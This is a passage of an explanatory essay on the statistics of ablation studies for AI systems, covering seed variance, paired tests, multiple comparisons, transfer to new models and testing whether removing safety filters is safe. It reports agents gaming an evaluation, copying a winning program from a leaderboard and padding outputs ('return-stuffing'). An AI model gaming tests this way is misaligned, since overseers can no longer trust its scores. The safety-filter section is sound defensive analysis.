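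A fixed-setting ablation also measures something narrower that retuning does not, which is how much the shipped system loses when a component fails. If the proofreader fails overnight, the assistant will keep retrieving ten passages and will lose 4 points until someone changes the setting. An engineer planning for outages needs that figure, as with the disabled retriever. The company can report, without any retuning, that its assistant as shipped scores 4 points lower when the proofreader is off. To claim that proofreading makes for a better assistant, it would have to run a separate hyperparameter search for the version without a proofreader.

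## Differences that chance or selection could produce

The company measured the 4-point difference for the proofreader in a single run on 100 questions. A second run might give a difference of 1 point or 7, so the usual argument needs its fourth premise, that neither chance nor selection explains the difference.

### Four sources of variation

A score can change for at least four reasons that have nothing to do with the component under test.

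| Source | What differs between repeats | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | which questions are in the test | more questions |
| Sampling at evaluation | the random choices a model makes as it writes an answer | more runs of the same system |
| Training seed | the starting values of the trained weights and the order of the examples | retraining with other seeds |
| Data draw | which training examples the developers happened to collect | retraining on freshly collected data |

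The company did not train its assistant's model, so only the first two apply here. If a system answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error from the choice of questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 70 correct answers out of 100, that is 4.6 points, which is larger than the proofreader's effect. Small tests can also rank systems in the wrong order. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 8.3 points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500.

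Each remedy works only on its own source. Suppose a team trains a model k times and evaluates each version m times on a fixed test. The variance of the average score is then

σ²_train/k + σ²_eval/(km).

If scores have a standard deviation of 4 points across training runs and 2 points across evaluations of the same model, the average from evaluating one trained model ten times has a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Training ten models and evaluating each once reduces that to 1.4 points. Both plans use ten evaluations, but the first includes only one training run, so it doesn't average out the variation from training. Neither plan reduces the error from the choice of test questions.

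### Repeated evaluations of the same model

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the variation from sampling alone. They ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on three maths tests, changing only the evaluation seed, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The shortest test, AIME 2024, has 30 questions, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points. A fixed model that answers 30 questions independently cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the 15-point figure is probably the gap between high and low runs.

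A standard deviation of even 5 points is enough to hide most published improvements. Several of the models were versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the gains from such training fell within the original model's range of scores across seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on a test this small. Ten runs would cut a standard deviation of 5 points to 1.6, though the test would still have only 30 questions.

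Developers can make scores steadier by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, but in these experiments that also lowered accuracy. Hardware also affects scores. On AIME 2024, one model's score varied by up to 8% across five computing clusters, so a team should run both versions in an ablation on the same machines.

### A score that moved 7.7 points

Evaluating a model repeatedly cannot show how much its score depends on a particular training run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) discovered this late in their project, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek, and accuracy did not improve. On 1,000 Greek questions in maths, commonsense and logic, the original Alibaba model scored 77.2 and the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5.

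For several weeks they treated this as a problem with the training data and built five more corpora to fix it, but none produced the missing gain. They attributed the differences between versions to better data selection, a better corpus or a changed training schedule. They then retrained one configuration, changing only the random seed, and the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The models always output the most likely next word, so sampling played no part, and the questions were the same each time. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any data or recipe effect they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

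The low run looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation between runs. In that run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, and its logic score fell from about 55 to 36.

A difference of more than 7.7 points could still be due to chance. The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.4 × √2 = 6.2. Chance alone would then produce differences of up to about 12 points in 95% of comparisons.

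The same noise weakens the study's negative findings. The researchers had rated their training examples for signs of real reasoning, such as backtracking, and predicted that training on the 15,607 best would score more than 2 points higher than training on the same number picked at random. The selected examples gave 69.5 and the random ones 69.0, and the researchers conclude that selection does nothing. But they had only one score for each version, so the result is also compatible with a benefit of several points. It shows they were wrong to think they had evidence for selection, but it is weak evidence about whether selection works.

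One accuracy effect did survive, and it came from a comparison close to an ablation. About half of the corpus was ordinary conversations without reasoning. Six training runs that left out this half averaged 73.6, while nine that added it in a second phase averaged 66.7. Only about 4 of the 5,005 ways to divide the 15 runs into groups of six and nine separate them this strongly, so the result would be unlikely if the recipe made no difference (p = 0.0008).

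These were the project's old runs, not a planned experiment, and they used different versions of the corpus. When the researchers allowed rearrangements only within a corpus version, there were just 16 possible arrangements, and the real one ranked second (p = 0.125). The order reversed with the OpenAI model, but each recipe had only one run. The effect is therefore well supported for the Alibaba model if corpus version did not matter much.

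Repetition also protects only against chance. All 12 fine-tuned versions had lower commonsense accuracy than the original model, by 3.0 points. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos re-asked 300 of the questions and requested only a letter, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points. Running more seeds could not have exposed that error, because every run used the same answer format.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

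The number of seeds a team needs for each version is approximately

n = 2 × ((z_α/2 + z_β) × σ / Δ)².

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the smallest true difference the team wants to detect. The value of z_α/2 is 1.96 for a 5% chance of reporting an effect that does not exist. The value of z_β is 1.28 for a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of size Δ (90% power), and 0.84 for 80% power. The factor of 2 is needed because both versions vary between seeds.

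| σ (points) | Effect Δ (points) | Power | Seeds per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 6.3 | 90% | 11 |
| 4.4 | 3.2 | 90% | 40 |
| 5 | 2 | 80% | 99 |

The first two rows are the Greek study's own examples. The 6.3-point effect was the largest it measured from single runs, and the researchers could not run 11 seeds per version, let alone 40. Halving the effect quadruples the number of seeds needed to detect it, so the small refinements that fill most ablation tables need the most seeds to confirm.

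The answer depends heavily on σ, which is hard to estimate from three runs. The Greek study's estimate of 4.4 points has a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. For detecting a 6.3-point effect, the formula gives 3 seeds at the lower end of that interval and about 400 at the upper end. It also assumes that scores are spread evenly around their average, which is doubtful if one run in three fails outright.

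### When the seed matters less

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, found that the training seed accounted for only a small part of the variation in how often an agent took the correct action on screens it had not trained on. They trained the 35-billion-parameter agent, which operates websites by clicking and typing, to correct particular mistakes. For each of three mistakes, they collected three separate batches of training examples and trained with eight seeds on each batch. The seed's share of the variance follows from the standard deviations they report.

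| Mistake | Data draw | Training seed | Unexplained differences between runs | Test screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing after the order is complete | 16% | 8% | 53% | 23% |
| Filling in the wrong form field | 21% | 9% | 35% | 35% |
| Failing to switch on a search filter | 48% | 10% | 34% | 7% |

The seed explains at most 10% of the variation. The data draw explains more in every row and is the largest source for the filter, which was the hardest of the three to correct. Evaluation contributed nothing, because retesting the same trained model gave the same result.

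Retraining can be unstable even when the seed accounts for only a small share of the differences. The unexplained column covers differences that remain after accounting for batch and seed, including any tendency of certain seeds to suit certain batches. When the researchers retrained the filter with an identical configuration, the success rate went from 0.05 to 0.86, so fixing the seed would not have made their results repeatable.

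Over ten runs on the filter, success rates clustered around 0.09 and 0.80, so an average near 0.5 describes hardly any of them. The statistical test for two clusters gives p = 0.07, which is only suggestive. An earlier draft reported 0 successes in 14 attempts and concluded that training could not fix this mistake. Sahu and Pandey withdrew that claim after repeating the training. They estimate that with this much variation, a true gain of 20 points would look like a loss in 25% to 34% of single-run comparisons.

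How a team draws its data also affects how much variation it sees. The standard deviation for the filter was 0.36 across new batches but 0.18 across subsamples of one batch. Three of the 10 runs with new batches fell below 0.10, compared with none of the 24 with subsamples. A team that only subsamples a single dataset may conclude that its results are stable when they depend on that dataset.

Results from other training runs vary much less between seeds. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write programs, basing the reward on tests at three levels of strictness. At each level they trained a 32-billion-parameter model with three seeds. The share of problems solved on the first attempt had a standard deviation of about half a point or less, for example 61.6 ± 0.2 at the strictest level. With 7 billion parameters,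 the standard deviation was about 0.7 to 1.0. For a 2-point effect, the formula gives one seed per version if σ is 0.5, compared with 99 if σ is 5.

The same runs varied more in how they failed. With the strictest tests, the 32B model's programs gave a wrong answer or crashed on 49.0% ± 3.3 of hard problems. Three seeds were still enough for the study's main comparison. Programs exceeded their time or memory limit on 17.3% ± 1.3 of hard problems after training with loose tests and on 8.7% ± 0.9 after training with strict ones, a difference more than nine times its standard error.

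These studies don't give a general figure for the noise in an ablation, because they involve different tasks, training methods and amounts of data. Even within one study, the noise depends on the measure. In the Greek study, the median length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words while accuracy varied by 7.7 points. So a team has to estimate σ for its own system and measure, preferably before it runs the ablations.

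### Paired comparisons

Researchers can often reduce the noise in a comparison without adding runs by making both versions share as many sources of noise as possible. If the two scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). The number of runs needed is therefore 1 − ρ times what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated.

Test questions are the easiest thing to share between two versions of a system. The company asked both versions of its assistant the same 100 questions, so it can compare them question by question. Suppose these were the results.

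| | Correct without proofreader | Wrong without proofreader |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct with proofreader** | 64 | 6 |
| **Wrong with proofreader** | 2 | 28 |

Treating the scores of 70 and 66 as if they came from separate sets of questions gives a standard error of 6.6 points for the difference. But on 92 questions both versions did equally well, and only the other 8 carry information about the proofreader. The paired standard error is

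√(6 + 2 − (6 − 2)²/100) = 2.8 points.

The 95% interval for the proofreader's effect is then roughly −1.5 to +9.5. Pairing has more than halved the margin of error, but 6 wins against 2 losses could still easily be luck. With 400 questions and the same proportions, the interval would be 1.3 to 6.7, which excludes zero. The company should also repeat the runs, since some of those 8 questions may have changed only because the model worded its answer differently.

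Two scores can differ widely just because they come from different questions. In an early comparison, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their model scored 17.5 points lower on Greek questions than on English ones. The English questions were easier, so the gap did not show that the model reasoned worse in Greek. When they used the same questions and changed only the language of the reasoning, the difference was +1.4 points, well within chance.

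Training runs are harder to pair. Giving both versions the same seed helps only if the seed affects both similarly, and removing a component may change the computation too much for that. For the agent that operates websites, the seed explained at most 10% of the variance, so sharing it would save few runs. Sharing the batch of training examples would help far more, cutting the number of runs for the search filter by almost half if a good batch helps both versions equally. The result would then apply only to those batches, so the team should still use several.

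### Ten ablations at once

Suppose a team removes ten components in turn, and none of them has any effect. If the team tests each difference at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty components, it is about 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten ablations and a threshold of 0.05, each ablation needs p < 0.005. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and sometimes detects more effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first one that misses its threshold. If the two smallest are 0.004 and 0.02, the first component passes and the second does not, although 0.02 would have been significant if it came from the only ablation.

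Stricter thresholds require more data. For ten tests, z_α/2 rises from 1.96 to 2.81, so detecting a 2-point effect with a σ of 5 and 80% power takes 167 seeds per version instead of 99. The team can offset some of this increase by running the full system more often than the others, because every row of the table uses its score. With ten ablations, it is most efficient to run the full system about √10, or three, times as often as each reduced version.

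The correction controls false alarms but does not fix exaggerated effect sizes. If ten removals have no effect and each reduced version is run once, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the lowest of the ten scores will on average be 6.8 points below the true score. When a paper highlights the component whose removal lowered the score most, part of that drop is therefore probably luck. The team can check by repeating that one comparison with new seeds and reporting only the new result. In Liu's agent study, removing memory raised the score in a single run but slightly lowered the average over ten seeds.

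### Which ablations reach the reader

A correction works only if it counts every test the researchers ran, but readers see only the tests they reported. Researchers choose which components to remove, when to stop adding seeds and which rows to include, and these choices can bias the results without any dishonesty. Kirouane and Petrocheilos note that each finding they later withdrew had matched their expectations, which is why they accepted it until they ran a control. Researchers who recheck only surprising results will publish more false confirmations than false surprises. Verma describes the field's published record as "the small fraction of runs that worked".

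Reviewers often notice missing ablations. Abramovich and Chechik examined roughly 22,800 conference submissions, and 5,960 of them, about a quarter, had a review that suggested a specific additional ablation.

Their benchmark tests whether a language model can help to find such gaps. In one task, which uses 83 papers with 230 ablations, the model reads a paper up to its method section and proposes five ablations. A panel of three models, including GPT-5.4, judges whether these match the paper's own ablations. In the other task, the model reads one of 350 full submissions and proposes two missing ablations, which the judges compare with the reviewers' requests. Averaged over both tasks, the best system, also built on GPT-5.4, found 45% of the original ablations, and a third of its proposals matched one. The models found ablations that removed a component more often than ones that modified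 it. For modifications, they tended to suggest different hyperparameters instead of a meaningful replacement.

Ten doctoral students tried the first task on one paper each. They scored 0.66 on a combined measure of how many ablations they found and how many of their proposals were right, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

The first task treats the authors' choices as the right answers, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce their omissions. Abramovich and Chechik partly checked for omissions in the papers they used in development. Of 105 ablations that GPT-5.4 proposed for those papers, 58 matched the authors' own and only 7 were valuable additions. This suggests that authors rarely overlook an ablation that is obvious from the method section, but it cannot show how often they run one and leave it out of the paper.

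An automated reader can also miss suspicious numbers in a printed table. *Act As a Real Researcher*, a benchmark by Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), has 82 tasks that resemble the work of a research intern. The best of 16 combinations of model and agent software completed 68.3% of them. In one task, the agent reviews a manuscript whose accompanying data are fabricated, with the same final decimal digit in every result. Only one combination noticed, while most criticised smaller flaws.

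Researchers can make selection visible by preregistering, which means publishing their planned comparisons and criteria for success before they run anything. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this for a later round of training meant to correct three faults in their model. Two almost disappeared. The third was that the model often ignored an instruction to reason in English. Its compliance rose by 9.1 points, which was less than their target. Without the published target, they could have presented all three as successes.

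### Four drops that do not add up

The ablation table in *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* has several of these problems. Removing the model's four components one at a time produces drops that total only 0.0284, less than a third of the full model's 0.0925 gain over its backbone network.

The overall gain is unlikely to be luck. The researchers split their 408 images into training and validation sets in six different ways, and the full model did better every time, by 0.053 to 0.111. The six results are not independent, because they reuse the same images, but even the smallest margin is several times the largest drop in the ablation table.

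The individual drops are much less certain, because each configuration was trained only once. For a separate experiment, the researchers retrained all five networks being compared, using the same seed and data, and the scores changed by up to 0.006. Two of the four drops are no larger than that, and a third is barely larger. For that experiment, the researchers also used a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the 136 validation scenes and scores both versions on each resample. They point out that the resulting intervals account for the choice of scenes but not for variation between training seeds.

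Noise could also affect all four drops in the same direction, since they share one run of the full model. If that run scored 0.006 too low, every drop is too small by 0.006 and their sum is too small by 0.024. But noise of this size cannot explain the whole discrepancy. Even if all six runs behind these figures were off by 0.006, each in the direction that would close the gap, the corrected drops would add up to 0.076, still short of the corrected gain of 0.0925. Larger errors are possible, because the 0.006 estimate comes from only five retrained networks.

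A more likely explanation is that the components overlap in function. All four are meant to help with thin or rare features such as roads and rivers, so when one is missing the others may provide much of the same benefit. A change that the table does not list could also be responsible. The full model's training includes a loss function called Lovász-softmax, which targets the overlap score directly and is not one of the four components. If the backbone was trained without it, some of the 0.0925 is due to that loss function.

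Training the model with all four components removed, over several seeds, would help to separate these explanations. If the score falls to the backbone's 0.4657, the four components account for the gain and their effects overlap. If it stays well above that, something not listed in the table is improving the model.

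## Whether the result holds for other measures, tasks and models

Even if the company repeats its test until it is sure that the proofreader adds 4 points, the result covers only one measure (the number of correct answers), one set of questions and one language model. The usual argument's fifth premise is that these represent the setting in which someone will use the claim. This premise fails if the score doesn't measure what the component is for, or if the effect changes with the task, the model, its size or the date.

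### What a component does and what the score counts

A component's function is the job it does in the system, while its score effect is how much one particular measure changes when it is removed. The company's memory is there so that customers don't have to repeat themselves. Removing it lowered the score by 2 points on the general questions, which rarely required memory, and by 13 points in the conversations where the last question depended on an earlier message. In the Lean study, search hardly changed the score of the agent that had a compiler, but it saved hundreds of compiler calls.

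A test can also be too hard to show a component's effect. *Harness the Memory* (2026) compared several kinds of memory in an agent run by an 8-billion-parameter model. On 270 group travel-planning tasks, every version earned between 2.6% and 4.0% of the available partial credit. With scores that close to zero, an ablation would make almost any memory look useless.

Even with a suitable measure, an ablation can give a misleading result if it is run on the tasks the developers worked on. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) removed the "exit gate", which controls when the agent may finish, from an agent with a 4-billion-parameter model. This did not reduce performance on the development tasks. On held-out tasks, it lowered the score by 0.077 and reduced how often the agent delivered a result from 88% to 73%.

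### An agent built on the scientific method

Both problems affected a recent ablation study, *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026). Smith built an agent that follows the scientific method. It states a hypothesis, predicts a score, writes a program, tests it and explains in writing any gap between prediction and result. When progress stalls, a second agent suggests a different way of looking at the problem. Both agents use the language model GLM-4.7.

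The task was to write an algorithm that finds motifs, the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The agent's algorithm scored 0.842 on average across 132 datasets, compared with 0.803 for the standard tool STREME, and ran 11 times as fast. The score is the probability of ranking a real binding sequence above a decoy. About a quarter of the versions the agent tested beat its previous best, and Smith at first took this as a sign that the hypotheses were working.

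To check, Smith registered an ablation plan in August 2026 and eventually tested ten versions of the agent. Each version had ten runs of 15 rounds, with the same model and the same training test of 15 synthetic datasets. As a control, Smith collected 114 single attempts made with the prompt from the full scaffold (the imposed scientific procedure) and 88 made with a prompt that had no scaffold. Each run gets 15 evaluations, so the fair comparison is the best of 15 independent attempts, which averages about 0.846 with either prompt.

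| Version | Mean score after 15 rounds | Compared with the best of 15 attempts (no-scaffold prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt: the problem, the test, a baseline and the last attempt | 0.890 | above |
| Full scaffold without reconciling predictions and results | 0.854 | above |
| No scaffold, but with record files | 0.850 | above |
| Full scaffold without notes on causes | 0.849 | marginally above |
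| No scaffold | 0.846 | the same |
| Full scaffold without predictions | 0.843 | marginally below |
| Full scaffold, with only an overall score as feedback | 0.832 | below |
| No scaffold, with only an overall score as feedback | 0.811 | below |
| Full scaffold with a compulsory worksheet | 0.807 | below |
| Full scaffold | 0.794 | below |

Seven of the ten versions failed to beat repeated sampling, counting the marginal case as a failure. The full scaffold came last and used about 111 million tokens per run, 7 to 8 times as many as 15 separate attempts. The minimal prompt used 6.9 million and was the only version that clearly beat both pools of single attempts. The agent's steady improvement is weak evidence of learning, because the best score so far cannot fall even when programs are drawn at random.

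The result for the full scaffold is less certain than its p-value of 0.999 or more suggests. Smith's test shows that repeated sampling would almost never produce an average as low as the full scaffold's. But the full-scaffold runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so their average has a standard error of about 0.026 and lies only two standard errors below 0.846. The runs clearly differed from repeated sampling, but their long-run average might be only slightly worse.

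The study provides even weaker evidence about individual steps. Removing any one of the predictions, the notes on causes or the reconciliation raised the score by 0.05 to 0.06, but removing the whole scaffold raised it by only 0.05. If the ten full-scaffold runs scored low by chance, they would produce this pattern, because all of these comparisons use those runs. With ten runs per version, the study could reliably detect only differences of 0.063 or more.

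The minimal prompt also lacks a matched control, as Smith acknowledges. Nobody sampled single attempts from that prompt, so its advantage could come from the loop or from a better prompt.

Preregistration made some of the study's problems easy to see. Smith had predicted that removing parts would not help, and stopped the planned tests when it became clear they would not confirm this. The paper labels the reversal a finding made after the fact. It also reports that two of the single attempts copied a winning program after reading the study's leaderboard. Smith deleted all 36 attempts from that period.

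### The ranking on a held-out test

Smith then scored 256 saved programs from the ten versions, along with the single attempts, on 53 real datasets. The full scaffold, which had come last on the training test, produced the best program of any version, at 0.8774. The best single attempt scored 0.8757 and the best program from the minimal prompt scored 0.8740, though these gaps are too small to mean much. Because these programs were picked in hindsight, their scores show what each method can reach, not what it usually delivers. The minimal prompt did not keep its large lead in score, but it still cost less.

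Optimizing for the training score eventually made programs worse. In one run without a scaffold, the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 while the training score kept climbing. Even without iteration, the program with the highest training score in the larger pool of single attempts did badly on real data. The problem extends beyond DNA and GLM-4.7. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined four program-search systems and found that two of them overfitted at least 30% of the problems on one benchmark.

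The scaffold also changed which programs the agent wrote. Smith counted an exploit called "return-stuffing", apparently padding the output with extra candidate motifs, in 13 of 61 cases with the minimal prompt and in none of 38 with the scaffold that lacked reconciliation. If the cases were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in a thousand. Neither version included reconciliation, so something else in the scaffold or its prompt must explain the difference, although Smith takes it as evidence that reconciliation changes the agent's behaviour.

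That difference could matter more to a developer than the training score. A table of scores would not show the effect of a scaffold that keeps the agent from gaming the test but adds nothing to the score.

### What one task and one model can support

Smith draws a much wider conclusion, that AI agents "do not reason their way past what training placed in the weights". On this view, automated research consists of sampling, selecting and recombining what a model already contains.

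The experiment cannot establish that. It used one task, one budget of 15 rounds and one model, which was older than the GLM 5.1 model from the same developer that Smith used to help draft the paper. The limit of what the model "contains" is also hard to define. Smith measures it by the best of 197 single attempts, but a larger pool would probably include a better one. Given enough attempts, sampling could in principle produce any program the model is able to write, so the claim can be tested only for a specified number of attempts.

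Other studies support part of the conclusion. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, a complex system that evolves programs, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. One simple method, independent sampling, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other, which shows the model some of its earlier programs, did so on six. These counts are rough because ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, but the researchers also found simple methods competitive in three other domains.

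They also found that, on one problem, the formulation mattered more than the choice of search system. Searching had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better). When the researchers rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. An ablation of the search systems would have missed this effect, because an ablation compares only the parts that someone varies, and all the systems shared the same formulation.

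The claim that sampling is enough holds up less well. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) changed only the starting point in repeated sampling, so that each new attempt starts from the best program so far. This improved results on packing circles into a square and on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, but made no significant difference on a third problem, about sets of numbers. Each problem used a different model, so the exception could be due to the problem or the model. Smith's best version, the minimal prompt, is also a loop.

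These results support the narrower claim that elaborate procedures around a model often do little better than simple ones with the same budget, although building on earlier attempts helps on some problems.

### Three figures about memory

Readers can also over-generalise by combining ablations from different papers. Du's survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the gap between agents with and without memory is "often larger than the gap between different LLM backbones" (the underlying models). Du supports this with three figures, but none matches what the original paper reports.

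*Generative Agents* (2023) simulated a town of 25 characters for two days with every component on. The researchers then interviewed the characters with some kinds of memory switched off, and 100 people ranked the answers by how believable they were. The full system got a rating of 29.89, the version without reflection (the step that turns experiences into general conclusions) 26.88, and human crowdworkers answering in character 22.95. The researchers think their method probably understates the difference. Du writes that without reflection the characters' behaviour became repetitive within 48 simulated hours, but the researchers never ran the town without reflection and did not observe this.

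Du also writes that *Voyager* (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, became 15.3 times slower at reaching milestones without its library of saved skills. That figure compares the full agent with a different one, AutoGPT, which took 92 rounds to make a wooden tool, while Voyager took 6. AutoGPT also lacked Voyager's automatic choice of tasks and its self-checking. Without the library, Voyager took 7 rounds. The library helped more later on, cutting the time to an iron tool from 29 rounds to 21, and it helped on all four unfamiliar tasks. (Du describes the 15.3 correctly elsewhere in the survey, as a gain over earlier agents.)

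The remaining figure is a fall in task completion from over 80% to about 45% when an agent with active memory has to rely on a long context instead. Du attributes this to a benchmark called MemoryArena, but *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates between 9% and 20% for every method. With the same small GPT-5 model, keeping the raw history in the prompt gave 16%, while five memory systems gave 12% to 14%. External memory did help on long web searches.

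The argument would fail even with accurate figures. The papers measured believability, rounds of play and completed tasks, which share no common scale, and "memory" meant something different in each. Comparing the effect of memory with the effect of model choice requires an experiment that varies both. Voyager did try a weaker model, and the stronger one found 5.7 times as many unique items.

*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) makes the comparison more directly, on a test of repairing real software. Here "scaffold" means all the software around the model. Among runs where each model was used with several scaffolds and each scaffold with several models, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the specific pairing of the two for 5%. These shares would change with a different selection of models, and memory may matter more in other tasks, but this result is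 the opposite of Du's general rule.

### What would justify transfer

A component's effect fails to transfer when the component interacts with the setting, just as it can interact with another component. *Model or Scaffold?* gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It reports a variance of 0.85 for the general effects of scaffolds and 0.31 for effects specific to one pairing of model and scaffold. A scaffold's advantage with one model should therefore have a correlation of 0.85/(0.85 + 0.31) = 0.73 with its advantage on another. This is good enough for a first guess, but it describes whole scaffolds on one benchmark.

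Replication gives better grounds for generalising a result. *Beyond the Model* (2026) added components one at a time to a simple coding agent. Specialised subagents raised the score by 5.9 points with one model and 4.5 with another, and a tool registry raised it by 4.6 and 3.5. The effects of planning and skills depended more on the model. In *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026), memory and context management seemed to help two models slightly and hurt a third, but every confidence interval included zero.

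The replications should cover different tasks as well as different models. *Harness^2* (2026) reports a component ablation with a single model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. On coding and web tasks, removing the agent's skills lowered scores the most, by 3.6 and 6.9 points. On office tasks, removing its scripts lowered scores the most, by 7.4 points.

Developers cannot test every setting, so they also need to know why a component works. In March 2026, Anthropic described coding agents that had to clear their context and restart from written notes. These resets prevented Claude Sonnet 4.5 from rushing to finish, as it tended to do when it approached what it took to be its context limit. This explanation implies that a model without that tendency would not need the resets. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked it, and an engineer removed them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight"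 on the newer model.

An explanation is more credible if it predicts a result before the test. When Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic said that the model planned more carefully and could work for longer. The engineer reasoned that it would no longer need the "sprints" that divided its work into small pieces, and removed them. The separate agent that checked the work still helped, but only on tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone. This account is one engineer's judgement of a few applications, without repeated scores, so it is more useful as an example of how to make such a prediction than as evidence of how large the effects were. Smith's preregistered prediction about the scaffold was also informative, because the test could show that it was wrong, and did.

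### Why a new model reopens the question

A new model changes both scores that a leave-one-out ablation compares. Suppose the company switches to a model that makes fewer mistakes in its drafts. The assistant might then score 75 with or without the proofreader, and the 4-point difference would disappear even though the proofreader had not changed.

The effect can also grow or change sign. In Liu's experiments, four components that each hurt an 8-billion-parameter tool-using agent helped a 70-billion-parameter one. A stronger model may no longer need help with planning, but it may also be better at following a plan. Scale can matter within one type of model too. Researchers dispute, for example, whether the gains from new optimizers shrink as models grow.

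The company therefore has to repeat its ablations when it changes models, and it can use its explanations to decide which component to test first. Anthropic's engineer first cut the agent back drastically, but could not match its earlier performance or tell which of the missing parts mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. The company should start with the proofreader, because it corrects a weakness that the new model may not have. The retriever is more likely to remain useful, because even a much better model will not have been trained on a manual that the company wrote last week.

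## Oversight components whose removal seems to change nothing

An oversight component is a part meant to detect or stop harmful or unauthorised behaviour, such as a monitor, a classifier or a human reviewer. These parts cost money on every request and sometimes block legitimate work. Removing one often leaves the measured score unchanged, so a team that wants a simpler pipeline may well remove them first.

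Suppose the company's assistant has two filters. A request filter blocks dangerous requests, such as questions about how to bypass the safety cut-out on a heater. An answer filter checks each reply before the customer sees it. An engineer switches off the request filter and repeats the 100-question test, and the assistant again answers 70 questions correctly.

### Inert, redundant and rarely needed parts

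Three kinds of filter would produce that result. An inert filter does nothing, perhaps because someone set its threshold so high that no request reaches it. A redundant filter works, but the answer filter stops the same requests. A rarely needed filter works and has no backup, but the test contained nothing for it to stop. The company can safely delete an inert filter. It can delete a redundant one only if the answer filter stays. If it deletes a rarely needed one, the next dangerous request will get through.

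To tell them apart, the company can collect 1,000 harmful requests and remove the request filter twice, once with the answer filter on and once with it off. The table shows how many extra harmful requests get through, assuming a working filter stops 900 of the 1,000.

| Request filter | 10,000 ordinary requests | 1,000 harmful requests, answer filter on | 1,000 harmful requests, answer filter off |
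|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully redundant | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Rarely needed, no backup | 0 | 900 | 900 |

A leave-one-out ablation on everyday traffic provides only the first column of numbers. Real filters fall between these rows because most partly overlap with their neighbours.

### What a non-significant difference rules out

A working filter can also look useless in a small test. Suppose the company sends 100 harmful requests to the assistant with and without the request filter. The language model refuses some of them by itself, but which ones it refuses varies between runs. Four requests get a harmful answer only when the filter is off, and one gets a harmful answer only when it is on, so removing the filter produces a net increase of 3 harmful answers. The usual paired test gives p = 0.375, and the engineer reports that the filter has no effect. But the 95% interval for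 the increase runs from about −1 to +7 harmful answers per 100 requests, so the test was too small to support that claim.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The company sets a margin of 2 harmful answers per 100 in advance, as it did with its earlier 2-point limit. It then assumes that removing the filter increases harmful answers by more than this margin, and rejects this assumption only if the data contradict it at the 5% level. The full test also checks for improvements larger than the margin, and a system passes when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margins. For a safety filter, only an increase in harm matters, so the company only needs to check that the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

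Here the upper end is about 6.6 per 100, so the filter's removal fails the test, but the company can still rule out any larger increase. Suppose a larger test uses 1,000 requests, of which 12 get a harmful answer only without the filter and 8 only with it. The upper end then falls to 1.1 per 100, and the removal passes.

### Filters that miss the same requests

When one filter backs up another, the effect of removing either depends on how often both miss the same requests. Suppose a request filter and an answer filter would each stop 900 of 1,000 harmful requests on their own, and the model itself refuses none. If their misses are independent, the answer filter misses 10% of the 100 requests that the request filter missed, so 10 get past both. If their misses share causes, such as training on the same examples, the overlap could be much larger, say 60.

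| Harmful requests | Independent misses | Shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters stop | 810 | 860 |
| Only the request filter stops | 90 | 40 |
| Only the answer filter stops | 90 | 40 |
| Neither stops | 10 | 60 |

Removing one filter adds 90 misses when the filters fail independently, but only 40 when their failures share causes. The pair with shared causes already lets through six times as many harmful requests before either filter is removed. A small increase in misses can therefore mean that the second filter never added much protection, though an engineer may mistake it for evidence of ample backup.

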